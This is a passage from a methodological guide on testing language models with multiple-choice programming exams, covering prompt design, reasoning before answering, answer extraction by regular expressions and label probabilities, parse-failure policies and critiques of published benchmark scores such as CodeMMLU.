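| Language syntax | 46.1% | 42.1% | 27.8% |
| Databases | 71.0% | 67.7% | 30.0% |
| Software principles | 69.9% | 56.8% | 34.7% |
| Other knowledge | 65.2% | 56.0% | 34.1% |
| Code completion | 67.7% | 86.6% | 24.4% |
| Fill in the blank | 54.4% | 79.1% | 44.8% |
| Code repair | 59.2% | 63.8% | 38.5% |
| Execution prediction | 51.3% | 38.3% | 57.4% |

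In Manh and colleagues' results, GPT-4o did worse with an example than without one on six of the nine tasks. Only the results on the other three support their claim that few-shot prompting is the most reliable strategy.

Even the gains may not come from the examples. In the zero-shot prompt for code completion, the unfinished code follows the word "Question:". The few-shot version also asks which option completes the code and marks the code off as a Python block. Either difference could explain some of the 19-point improvement. The zero-shot and few-shot knowledge prompts are much more alike, yet accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points when the prompt included one solved question about searching a sorted array. It is hard to see why that example would lower accuracy so much. The paper also gives two different overall scores for GPT-4o, 56.4% and 65.0%, so the columns may come from runs that differ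 in other ways.

Solved examples need as much checking as exam questions because they can teach bad reasoning or the wrong format. One of CodeMMLU's prompts includes an example with written reasoning about a missing piece of code. The reason given for rejecting one option is that it "does not increment the index", but the real fault is that the option uses a variable without ever giving it a value. Another example, about recognising vowels, explains why option B works but omits "The answer is (B)", although the other examples end that way and the script looks for that phrase.

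Examples should also come from outside the exam. CodeMMLU's solved fill-in-the-blank example uses the same problem about intervals as a benchmark question printed in the paper. One leaked answer hardly matters among 2,129 questions, but it would matter in a 35-question final test.

Current models rarely need an example to reply with a letter, because a plain instruction is enough. Examples remain useful for completion models and unusual formats.

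### Reasoning before the answer

The last column of the CodeMMLU table seems to show that thinking step by step sharply lowers scores on everything except predicting what happens when code runs. Manh and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning led GPT-4o to wrong answers on questions that only required knowledge, and they print replies in which this happened, such as the one about autoboxing. They relate the result to *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024), which found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and code tracing is similar work.

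However, a fall from 87.0% to 37.1% is too large to explain with a few overcomplicated answers. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.8% on language syntax, where random guessing would give roughly 25%. The script counted a reply as unanswered when it could not find a label, and long replies are harder to read automatically. The wording also changed. In the printed chain-of-thought prompt for execution prediction, the question is which option repairs the bug, but the options are outcomes such as "Runtime Error". The question was apparently copied by mistake from the code repair prompt, and it affects the one task where chain of thought seemed to help. Given these problems with answer extraction and wording, the comparison is weak evidence for or against chain of thought.

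Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar collapse in accuracy and fixed it. Five of their models averaged 79.6% on ARC-Challenge under the ordinary prompts but only 14.2% when they had to reason first, because the scoring rule missed letters at the end of long replies. The researchers then added a short answer cue after each model's reasoning and allowed only A, B, C or D as the next token. Average accuracy rose to 80.8%, only slightly higher than under the ordinary prompts.

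A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer label cannot influence which label it chooses. For example, one CodeMMLU question asks for the output of a C++ program. Under the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o chose "Compile time error", which matched the key, and then gave as the reason that a method was using protected members of its own class. C++ allows that, so the explanation was wrong, but the answer was still marked correct.

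Savelka and colleagues had the same problem when they retested GPT-4 on some of the questions it had missed. They removed the text that discouraged explanations and added, "Give your answer, then provide your reasoning". This corrected some but not all of the errors. Since the answer came first, the improvement must have come from the changed wording or from cases where GPT-4 revised its answer after explaining it. A better test would have asked for the reasoning first.

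### One request or two

A researcher can also separate solving the question from stating the answer. Gabay and colleagues did this with the Tel Aviv exams:

1. The first request said that the question came from a data structures course and asked the model to solve it.
2. The second request repeated the first along with the model's reply, and asked for the final answer as a number with no other text.

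For the running example, the first reply might be a paragraph about floor division and the second just "1". The script then doesn't have to search a long explanation for a label. This method requires an extra request for every question, and there is a small risk that the two replies will give different answers, so it is worth saving both.

Gabay and colleagues found two requests more effective than one but give no figures. Karmakar and Chatterjee's repair adds a cue after the reasoning, which works much like a second request, so their results give a rough estimate of the benefit. The repair gave 80.8%, while searching the original replies for phrases such as "Final answer" gave 75.5%. Most of that gap came from one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. A second request may add little for a model that finishes its replies.

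The Tel Aviv study also tested adding "Solve it step by step" to the first request, with five runs per question in each condition. When its topic results are weighted by number of questions, GPT-4o's accuracy is 58.5% with the added sentence and 56.7% without it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, the figures are 59.9% and 61.1%. (A question that covers several topics counts more than once in these averages.) Accuracy changed more on individual topics. For example, GPT-4o gained 18 points on lower bounds for sorting, but that topic has only 17 questions, so the gain is about three questions.

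Gabay and colleagues suspect that the sentence made little difference because the companies had already built such techniques into their models. A simpler explanation is that both versions of the prompt let the model write out a solution before giving a number. The study compares reasoning with and without a reminder to reason, and does not measure how the models would have done if they had to answer immediately.

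### The form of the answer

A script can easily read a reply that contains only the label. Asking for the label with the option's text, as in "B. print", takes a few more tokens but can reveal mistakes. In the reply "B. 8.0" to the running example, for instance, the label and text don't match. Some services can also force a reply into a fixed structure with named fields. If the researcher wants an ordinary chat model to reason, the reasoning field must come before the answer field.

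Option labels can clash with names or values in the question. Numbers suit many exams, but in the running example option 2 would be 2.0 and option 4 would be 4.0, so a reply of "4" could mean the label or the value. Letters can also clash, as in a CodeMMLU question about inheritance in C++ code, where both the classes and the options are labelled A to D. GPT-4o's reasoning on it contains statements about class C inheriting from A next to its verdict on option C. A model may confuse the two uses of C, and so may a script that extracts its answer. The researcher should use a program to find questions containing names or values that match their labels, and switch those questions to another set, such as "Option 1" to "Option 4" or P to S. Renaming the classes would also solve the problem, but it would change the code under test.

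Questions with several correct options need their own instruction. The two Python Essentials courses include such questions, while every question in the third course has exactly one correct option. The completion template is ambiguous about how many options to choose, because "the right ones" appears in its preamble and "the correct answer" in its last line. If students see "choose two", the prompt should include it too. If students have to work out the number themselves, the prompt should state that one or more options may be correct and that the reply must list all of them.

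Putting that sentence above every question would be a mistake, because it encourages the model to select extra options. Even without it, GPT-4 once marked all four options correct on a question with one right answer. A researcher can use one wording for single-answer questions and another for the rest, as long as the script selects the wording based on the instructions students received, not the answer key.

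### Temperature and output limit

Savelka and colleagues tried several temperatures before settling on 0. Of the 67 questions with code that GPT-4 then missed, it answered 8 correctly at a higher temperature. The net gain on the whole exam would presumably have been smaller, because the researchers examined only the questions GPT-4 had missed, and it would have lost some of the others. A researcher who wants to measure how stable the answers are should repeat the whole exam.

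Temperature can also differ between the models in a comparison, as when Gabay and colleagues set it to 0.2 for Claude and 0.7 for their two small open models. Some services don't let users set a reasoning model's temperature, so repeated runs are the only way to see how much its replies vary. Even at temperature 0, a commercial service may not return the same reply every time.

The output limit has to fit the kind of reply. The 500-token limit in the Python-course studies was plenty for "A. The code causes a runtime error" and would usually cover a short trace of the program. Gabay and colleagues allowed Claude 1,024 tokens and the small models 2,048. A reasoning model may need many thousands of tokens for a hard question, and services often count its hidden reasoning towards the limit. With a limit of 500, the model might use every token on hidden reasoning and return no visible reply.

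A short token limit may explain one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's results. They allowed 32 tokens for an answer, or 256 under the chain-of-thought prompt. The model whose scores varied most between prompts was a small DeepSeek model trained on the output of a reasoning model. Such a model tends to start with its reasoning, so a 32-token limit would often cut it off before it gave an answer letter. The researchers don't draw this conclusion, but it is a more ordinary explanation than an unusual sensitivity to wording.

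Most services report whether a reply ended naturally or reached the token limit. The script should save this information, and the researcher should rerun every question whose reply was cut off, using a higher limit.

### Getting code into the prompt intact

A question can be correct in the researcher's file and still reach the model damaged. Many scripts strip or merge spaces as they fill in a template, which can destroy Python's indentation. A solved example in CodeMMLU's code repair prompt shows how much can depend on this. One of its options adds these lines to a loop that searches for two numbers with a given sum:

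```python
if i == len(nums) - 1:
    return None
complement_map[num] = i
```

With this indentation, the option works as well as the keyed one. If the last line is indented as far as `return None`, it never runs, and the option is wrong. In a copy without indentation, nobody can tell which version the writer meant.

The same example also contains the line `complement_map = {{}}`. Python templates use doubled braces for single ones, so the model probably received `{}`, an empty dictionary. If a script sends the template without filling it in, the model receives `{{}}`, which makes Python raise an error. Mistakes like these are only visible in the finished prompt, so the researcher should save the exact text sent to the model and run the code from a sample of the saved prompts. A line of three backticks above and below the code also helps to separate it from the English.

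The template in the Python-course studies puts each option on a single line, so it has no room for options that are multi-line programs. One question instead lists four short programs in the stem and offers "Program 1" to "Program 4" as options A to D. Alternatively, each option can have its own code block directly under its label.

Several pieces of code in one prompt can also interfere with each other. Savelka and colleagues describe a question with a function called `mystery` and four options, each pairing a call to the function with a proposed result. GPT-4 explained the function and identified the correct result when asked about the function by itself, but accepted all four options when it had to check them together. Sending each option separately might have avoided this, but it would have changed the exam by replacing one multiple-choice question with four true/false questions.

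With a screenshot, the model must also read the image. If it misreads `//` as `/` in the running example, it will work out the output as 8.0 and pick option C, as would a test taker who doesn't know floor division. To tell these mistakes apart, the researcher can have the model transcribe the picture in a separate request and compare the result with the original. Someone measuring programming ability should normally send text, but a teacher worried about cheating may want to test photographs of the screen, since students may use them.

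### Letting the model run the code

In 2023, Savelka and colleagues described giving language models tools such as a Python interpreter as an active area of research. Many chat services now include one. A model with an interpreter can run the two divisions with "2" and "4" in place of the calls to `input()`, get a `ZeroDivisionError` and choose A. The question then tests whether the model can set up the run and match the result to an option, which is useful programming work but doesn't require tracing the code.

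A model that can run code can answer nearly every question about output and most fill-in-the-blank questions, but running code doesn't help with a question about what autoboxing means. A model with an interpreter may therefore score much higher on questions with code than on questions without, and the difference is weak evidence of what it can work out unaided. Web search is a bigger problem, since the model may find the question and its answer online.

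A teacher who wants to know how well students could score by cheating with a model should leave its tools on, because students will use them. The tools should be off when the goal is to measure how well the model traces code. The model may ignore an instruction not to run code, so it is safer to use an API that offers no tools and to check the logs for tool use.

### What to publish about the prompt

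Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend printing the template word for word, stating where the instruction stands and keeping the full replies so that others can score them again. For a programming exam, a report should give:

- the exact version of each model, the dates of the runs, and whether the researchers used a chat website or a programming interface
- the full text of every message, including the system message and any solved examples, with at least one filled-in prompt exactly as the model received it
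- every difference between the prompts for different models
- the source of the solved examples, and confirmation that none of them is in the exam
- whether the model could reason before answering, and the effort level or token budget of a reasoning model
- the number of requests per question, with the wording of each
- the option labels, the requested form of the answer and what the prompt said about the number of correct options
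- the temperature, any other sampling settings and the number of runs
- the output limit, whether hidden reasoning counts towards it and how many replies reached it
- the tools available to the model, and how often it used them
- how the researchers handled indentation, code in the options and images
- every version of the prompt they tried, the score for each and how they chose the main one

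## Extracting the answer from the model's output

A script can find the model's answer by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels immediately after the prompt, or by letting the model write a reply and searching the text. Comparing probabilities always returns an option, even if the model would have written something else. Searching the text can return the wrong option or none at all. Either error can change a model's score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

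### Comparing the probabilities of the labels

For the running example, the script sends the completion prompt that ends in "The correct answer:" and looks up the probability of each label as the next token. This is the *first-token probability*. The chosen option is

the label *L* in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(*L* | prompt)

Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options takes one short run, involves no random sampling and never causes a parse failure. However, many commercial services limit or withhold these probabilities, and a reasoning model has to finish its reasoning before its probabilities are very informative.

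The script can also score the full text of each option. It adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

score = log P(*t*₁ | prompt) + log P(*t*₂ | prompt, *t*₁) + …

The length of an option can change which answer is selected. Suppose option A, "The code causes a runtime error", has six tokens and a total probability of 0.02, while option C, "8.0", has three tokens and a total probability of 0.05. The script selects C if it compares total probabilities. If it divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, it selects A, because the geometric mean probability per token is about 0.52 for A and 0.37 for C. Neither method is clearly right, so a report should state which one it used.

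If all the labels start with the same token, the evaluator has to score more than the first token. The labels "Option 1" to "Option 4", for example, avoid clashes with class names, but they all start with the token "Option" and differ only in the number that follows.

### Option mass

The *option mass* is the total probability of the permitted answers at the point where the script reads the answer. With four single-letter labels, it is P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D). Here are some invented numbers for a chat model that is about to explain the running example before it answers:

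| Next token | Probability | Share among the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | |
| Let | 0.07 | |
| A | 0.002 | 20% |
| B | 0.001 | 10% |
| C | 0.006 | 60% |
| D | 0.001 | 10% |
| All others | 0.02 | |

The option mass is 0.01. Many scripts *renormalise*, which means dividing each label's probability by the option mass so that the four shares add up to 100%. The model then appears to have chosen option C fairly confidently, even though it was about to write something like "The first division sets `x` to 0" and might well have ended its reply with A. The renormalised shares don't show how small the option mass was, so the script has to save it separately.

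A high option mass can also be misleading. A reply that starts "A `ZeroDivisionError` occurs" begins with the word "A", which the script can't distinguish from the label. In the running example, the runtime error happens to be option A, so the script records the right answer. If it were option C, the script would still record A and mark a correct reply wrong.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two methods disagree. They gave six chat models questions from MMLU, a large set of academic exam questions, and told them to reply with only a single letter. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the most probable label for the first token differed from the answer in the written reply on 51.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written reply. For Mixtral 8x7B, the methods disagreed on 9.0% of questions, but the accuracies were 65.9% and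 66.3%. The differences nearly cancelled out, so similar accuracies don't show that two methods extract the same answers.

Wang and colleagues also found that an example of the answer format can distort the probabilities. When the template for survey questions contained the line "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. These models are now old, and the larger ones already had fewer mismatches, so the percentages don't show how current models behave.

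### Spaces and the start of the answer

After "The correct answer:", a model normally produces a token that combines a space and a letter. A script that looks up the bare letters therefore compares four tokens that the model hardly ever produces in that position.

Putting a space before every option can cause a different error. Some tokenisers split a space and a digit into two tokens, so options labelled 1 to 4 all begin with the same space token, and the script reads the same probability for all four. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this error on a numerical rating scale. Adding the space raised the option mass on one small Qwen3 model from almost zero to 0.994, but the scores couldn't distinguish the ratings because they all shared a first token. The paper also cites earlier work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which handling the space differently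 changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of some models.

To avoid both errors, the script should tokenise each label as a continuation of the finished prompt, and confirm that the first tokens differ.

A chat model's reply may not start with the answer, so the researcher can supply the first words of the reply, such as "The correct option is:", and read the next token. These words go at the start of the model's turn, not in the user's message, and some services don't let researchers write part of the model's turn. A completion prompt that ends in "The correct answer:" already has the same effect.

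*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested supplying the start of the model's answer, called prefilling, on eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 14 benchmarks, none of them about programming. The average gain ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Asking for only the label in the prompt was less dependable. On an easy set of science questions, that instruction lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 90.2% to 78.7%, while prefilling raised it to 94.7%. Prefilling sometimes lowered scores too, and Gemma-7B lost 13 points on a benchmark of moral decisions.

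They also checked whether the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid label. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, it was valid on 9.5% of questions before the repair and 99.3% after. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so the repair doesn't always work.

A model can score well even when its share of valid labels is low. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token was a label only 2.4% of the time, but comparing just the labels' probabilities gave the right answer on 97.1% of questions.

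Guo and colleagues describe a case where the ranking was useless. Their main test asked the model for forecasts rather than exam answers. The prompt quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers who had only a short note would answer it correctly. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, the model gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five forecasts a combined probability of about five trillionths. When allowed to write freely, it answered the quoted question and then forecast 50.

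Renormalising over the five numbers still produced a normal-looking forecast. Guo and colleagues scored these forecasts by how often a passage the reader got right had a higher forecast than one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance. Three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49. Supplying the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62 and brought the median option mass above one half on all nine models they checked. But the forecasts' squared error was still slightly higher than that of always forecasting 50%, so a high option mass doesn't guarantee a good answer.

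A programming exam could create a similar conflict. If a stem ends with "Write down the output" and the script reads only letters, the model may start with the output instead of a letter. Guo and colleagues treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a warning, and that threshold is sensible for exams too. When the median is below it, the researcher should let the model write freely on a sample of questions and compare those answers with the ones from the probabilities.

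### A sequence of rules for reading text

When the model writes a full reply, the usual tool is a *regular expression*, a pattern that software searches for in text. A script can try several patterns in turn, starting with the strictest:

1. **Strict pattern.** The whole reply is a label, or its last line is "Answer: X".
2. **Sentence.** The reply contains "the answer is X" or "X is correct". If there are several matches, the last one counts.
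3. **Option text.** The text in a box, or the last line, is identical to one of the options.
4. **Last letter.** The script takes the last capital A, B, C or D that stands by itself.

If none of the four rules finds an answer, the result is a parse failure. The table shows what each rule returns for five invented replies to the running example, in which A is correct. The last column gives the result of trying the rules in order and stopping at the first that finds an answer. The third reply uses `\boxed`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around a mathematical result.

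| Reply | Strict | Sentence | Option text | Last letter | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | none | none | A | A |
| `x` becomes 0, so the correct answer is A. | none | A | none | A | A |
| `\boxed{The code causes a runtime error}` | none | none | A | none | A |
| The answer is C, because 4 / 0.5 is 8.0. Wait, `//` rounds down, so the next line divides by 0. It must be A. | none | C | none | A | C |
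| Option C would need ordinary division. Here `x` is 0, so the next line | none | none | none | C | C |

The sequence handles the first three replies correctly. The fourth reply switches to a different answer, but its final sentence doesn't match the sentence pattern, so the script records the earlier answer. Adding "it must be X" to the pattern would fix this reply but would miss the next model's correction, which would be worded differently.

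The fifth reply ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. The last-letter rule still extracts C from a remark about why C is wrong. Moving this rule to the top of the list would fix the extraction for the fourth reply but not the fifth.

It is safer to run all four rules on every reply and set aside any reply where two rules disagree. This catches the reply where the model changes its answer, and the saved record of replies that hit the token limit catches the truncated one. If the output includes a reasoning model's train of thought, the script should remove it before searching, because it may contain options the model considered and rejected.

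Small details of a pattern can change which answer it extracts. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a pattern for extracting the last answer letter in a reply, but it requires a character on each side of the letter. The pattern therefore finds nothing in a reply consisting only of "A". In a reply that ends "Answer: A" without a full stop, it would skip the final letter and might pick up an earlier one.

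### Hazards in replies about code

The letters A to D often appear in text about programming, most obviously in the name of the language C. If a reply ends "The answer is A. This would also fail in C.", the last-letter rule records C. A common test for a standalone letter is that no letter, digit or underscore is next to it, but the C in "C++" and "C#" also passes this test.

Sentence patterns have the same weakness. One of the 18 patterns in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) accepts any capital letter after the word "is". That may be fine for history questions, but in a reply about code, "The language is C." would count as choosing option C.

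Names in the code can also be confused with option letters, as in the CodeMMLU question whose classes were called A to D. So can a program's output. For example, `print(chr(65))` prints A. If option C reads "A", the reply "It prints A" is correct, but a script that looks for letters records option A instead of C.

Some benchmark software lowercases text and removes punctuation and spaces before comparing it. Jo and colleagues describe a rule of this kind in HELM, a widely used set of evaluation tools. This is harmless for city names, but it can erase the differences between code options. Removing punctuation turns `num < 0`, `num > 0` and `num <= 0` into the same string, and lowercasing makes Python's `True` identical to JavaScript's `true`. Code options need an exact comparison that ignores only an outer pair of backticks and spaces at the ends.

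The sentence rule can fail on questions that ask for a false statement. A correct reply may check each statement and conclude "B is correct, so the false one is D," but the rule finds "B is correct" and records B. Questions with several correct options need a script that collects a set of labels, since an answer recorded as a single label can never get full marks.

To find these problems before the real run, a researcher can write a dozen awkward replies to exam questions and check by hand what the script returns for each.

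### How much the choice of rule can change a score

Jo and colleagues applied five extraction rules to five open reasoning models. Three were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two were 8-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek trained using output from its larger reasoning model, R1. Each rule extracted the answer from a different pattern: a strict phrase, a letter in brackets near the end, a format requested in the prompt, a wider set of phrases such as "X is the answer", or the last single capital letter. A reply without a readable answer counted as wrong.

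On MMLU, the order of the Qwen3 models depended on the rule. The smallest came first under the strict phrase, and the middle one came first under both the wider set of phrases and the last letter. These are the scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder version:

| Method | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B | R1-Llama 8B | R1-Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict phrase | 15.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 10.9% |
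| Letter in brackets | 47.2% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 38.0% | 41.3% |
| Requested format | 52.6% | 59.5% | 45.8% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| Wider set of phrases | 68.4% | 65.2% | 64.2% | 37.6% | 53.5% |
| Last letter | 66.8% | 63.4% | 62.0% | 42.2% | 45.3% |
| Benchmark's own rule | 72.1% | 69.4% | 64.6% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Restated answer | 77.0% | 72.6% | 72.0% | 43.6% | 66.4% |

The largest model's score ranges from 15% to 77% depending on the extraction rule. Anyone who saw the 15% produced by the strict phrase would suspect the script. Moderate differences are more worrying because the resulting scores look plausible. For example, switching from the wider set of phrases to the benchmark's own rule raises the largest model's score by 3.7 points and the smallest Qwen3 model's by only 0.4.

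Some replies had no final answer. The researchers capped the output at 4,096 tokens, and on MMLU between 2.8% and 6.8% of replies reached the cap while the model was still reasoning, mostly because it had begun to repeat itself. For the three models where the wider set of phrases was the best rule, it found no answer in 31% to 55% of these replies. Rules that look only for letters found no answer in less than 8%, but more than half of the answers they did find were wrong because they took a letter from the middle of the reasoning.

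### Asking the model to restate its answer

The last row of the table comes from a method that Jo and colleagues call Answer Regeneration. The script sends the question and the model's whole output back to the model, adds "Answer:" and switches off further reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, it then compares the probabilities of the labels. This combines the two families of method, since the model has already worked out an answer when the script reads the probabilities. It resembles the repair by Karmakar and Chatterjee, who added an answer cue after each model's reasoning.

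On MMLU, restating the answer raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size. Jo and colleagues take this ranking as a sign that the method is more accurate, but it is weak evidence because it assumes that larger models must do better. Their stronger evidence comes from 300 replies on which restating and the rules disagreed. They labelled these replies by hand, and the restated answers matched the labels far more often.

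Some of the gain may come from better answers rather than better extraction, because the extra request gives a model with unfinished reasoning another chance to choose. Jo and colleagues also had other models do the restating. When a model with only 1 billion parameters restated the answers of the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 86.9%, against 87.1% when the Qwen3 model restated its own. Such a small model could hardly have solved the questions itself, so most of the answers must have been in the text. But when Qwen3 8B restated the answers of the weaker R1-Llama, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. Some of those extra correct answers probably came from Qwen3's own knowledge.

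The model under test should therefore restate its own answers, as Jo and colleagues recommend. A report should also give a separate score for finished replies, because the second request gives the model less opportunity to do new work on them.

### Agreement with human readers

Molfese and colleagues asked four people to read 1,000 replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and identify the answer in each, or mark the reply as having no valid answer. The researchers compared these judgements with the answers obtained using 18 regular expressions, first-token probabilities and xFinder, a pair of language models that another team had trained to extract answers.

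They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If four labels are equally common, two readers who choose at random agree 25% of the time. A script that matches the human reading on 93% of replies then has a kappa of (0.93 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.91. The table gives kappa multiplied by 100.

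| Reader | No format requested | Reasoning requested | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| A second person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

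When replies follow a fixed format, the answers extracted by regular expressions match human readings almost as closely as human readings match each other. When the model reasons before answering, the kappa between regular expressions and human readings falls to 84.3, which means the expressions misread roughly one reply in eight. Trained extractors misread about one in thirteen. People find these replies only slightly harder to read than fixed-format ones, so most of the replies that the software misreads do contain an answer.

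xFinder usually returns a label even when the reply contradicts itself, which is a reason not to recommend model-based extractors for every evaluation. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option but whose last line gave a different one, and another 1,000 that argued for several options. The larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer.

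More seriously, an extractor may answer the question itself. The researchers wrote replies that didn't commit to any option and gave them to xFinder along with the question. With one such reply on general exam questions, the larger xFinder model returned a label 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those labels matched the answer key. A model under test would have received marks for answers it never gave. Leaving the stem out of the extractor's input should make this harder, and the extractor needs only the reply and the options.

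Training also makes extraction more accurate. When Wang and colleagues tested ways of reading replies to survey questions, simple string matching was right 55% of the time. A language model that had not been trained for the task and was given no examples was right 35% of the time. Training it on 80 labelled replies raised this to 96%, and training it on about 1,000 raised it to 99%. A current model would surely score above 35% without such training, but a researcher should still check any extractor against a few hundred replies read by hand, including extra replies for which the extraction rules give different answers.

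Those readers need a rule for replies that contradict themselves. Suppose a reply to the running example correctly traces the code to a runtime error and then ends "Answer: C". Molfese and colleagues' readers would mark it invalid, while a teacher grading a form would go by the ticked box and mark it wrong. The final stated label is the natural choice for an exam score, but such replies are worth counting separately because they contain correct code tracing that the score ignores.

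### What to do with replies that have no readable answer

Even a careful script leaves some parse failures. Suppose a model takes the 200 questions from Tel Aviv, the script reads 180 replies, and 150 of those are correct. The score depends on what happens to the other 20:

| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 150 / 200 | 75.0% |
| Give credit for a random guess among four options | 155 / 200 | 77.5% |
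| Leave them out | 150 / 180 | 83.3% |
| Assume all were correct | 170 / 200 | 85.0% |

Leaving out replies from which no answer can be extracted is the hardest policy to defend. Models tend to write longer replies to harder questions, and extraction fails more often on longer replies, so this policy removes difficult questions from the exam. It also means that two models are no longer scored on the same questions.

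Counting extraction failures as wrong makes sense if the model will be part of software that needs replies in a fixed format. If the score is for a teacher worried about cheating, a person should read the failed replies, because a student would read them too. If the aim is to measure programming knowledge, it is best to rerun truncated replies, ask the model to restate any other unreadable answer, and count any reply that still has no answer as wrong.

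Whatever the policy, the report should give the number of parse failures for each model, divided into truncated replies, refusals and answers in an unexpected form. Readers can then calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. Here they are 75% and 85%, so another model that scores 80% could be better or worse than this one.

### A disputed result: DeepSeek R1 on CodeMMLU

CodeMMLU shows why these counts matter. Manh and colleagues used simple patterns that accepted either a direct answer of A, B, C or D or the phrase "answer is" followed by a label, and they marked any other reply as unanswered. Under this rule, DeepSeek R1 scored 43.9%, below the 49.1% of DeepSeek V3, the ordinary chat model it is based on. Manh and colleagues conclude that R1 reasons too much, noting that it wrote the longest replies without scoring higher.

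That explanation is reasonable for questions of simple recall, where a long argument can lead a model away from an answer it knows. The results by task fit it only in part:

| Task | R1 | V3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries and frameworks | 71.5% | 87.0% | −15.6 |
| Language syntax | 39.1% | 43.9% | −4.8 |
| Databases | 63.9% | 66.9% | −3.1 |
| Software principles | 56.1% | 54.9% | +1.3 |
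| Other knowledge | 56.1% | 60.4% | −4.3 |
| Code completion | 56.7% | 56.1% | +0.6 |
| Fill in the blank | 33.3% | 41.3% | −8.1 |
| Code repair | 42.1% | 51.3% | −9.2 |
| Execution prediction | 39.2% | 46.0% | −6.8 |

R1's largest loss is on libraries and frameworks, as we would expect if it overthinks simple questions. But it is slightly ahead on software principles, which also test knowledge, and almost 7 points behind on predicting what happens when code runs, a code-tracing task where writing out the steps ought to help. Parse failures could cause losses on both knowledge and code-tracing questions, especially if long reasoning traces ran into an output limit.

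There are other signs that the script missed answers in this benchmark. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model from 2024, scored 4.9% on code completion in the main results, where guessing among four options would give 25%. When Manh and colleagues ran the same task with the correct option moved to each position in turn, the same model scored between 63% and 74%. A model that does this well with the correct answer in any position can't plausibly fall to 4.9% because it doesn't understand the code. The likeliest cause is a fault in the prompt or in reading the replies. (Very low scores on execution prediction are harder to interpret, since a model could get them by repeatedly choosing the same wrong outcome.)

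This evidence doesn't prove that R1's replies had the same problem, and Manh and colleagues' results tables don't settle it because they give accuracies without the number of unanswered questions. Another reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had the highest score, 62.4%, and Manh and colleagues think it is better at deciding when to reason. But OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so the script received only o3-mini's final reply, while R1's much longer output may have included all its reasoning.

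The saved replies would show which explanation is right, without running either model again. The first step is to count how many of each model's replies the script marked as unanswered, and how many of those had hit the output limit. A person, or a restating request, could then recover the answers from the complete replies. If R1 still scored lower, the next step would be to read its replies to the questions that only V3 got right, and check whether R1 had reached the correct answer and then changed it.

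R1 scored 5.2 points below V3. If fewer than 5.2% of R1's replies were unreadable, parse failures can't explain the whole gap, even if every unreadable reply contained the right answer. They would explain all of it if about 10.5% of R1's replies were unreadable, all of V3's were readable, and R1's readable replies were as accurate as V3's.

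## Computing the score and comparing models

Once the script has an option for every question, accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Interpreting the score takes longer, because it depends partly on which questions were in the exam and partly on lucky guesses, and published tables sometimes contain mistakes. The figures published in the Carnegie Mellon and Tel Aviv studies are detailed enough to check for all three problems.

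### Scores on the Python courses and on newer exams

Savelka, in *From GPT-3 to GPT-4*, gives these scores for the 530 Python questions:

| Course | Questions | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python Essentials 1 | 149 | 36.9% | 64.4% | 87.2% |
| Python Essentials 2 | 148 | 39.2% | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Practical Programming with Python | 233 | 36.9% | 61.8% | 79.0% |
| Total as printed | 530 | 37.5% | 64.3% | 84.1% |

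"GPT-3" here is text-davinci-001 and "GPT-3.5" is text-davinci-003. Savelka and colleagues also tried a crude baseline that picks the option whose wording overlaps most with the question, and it scored 23.4%.

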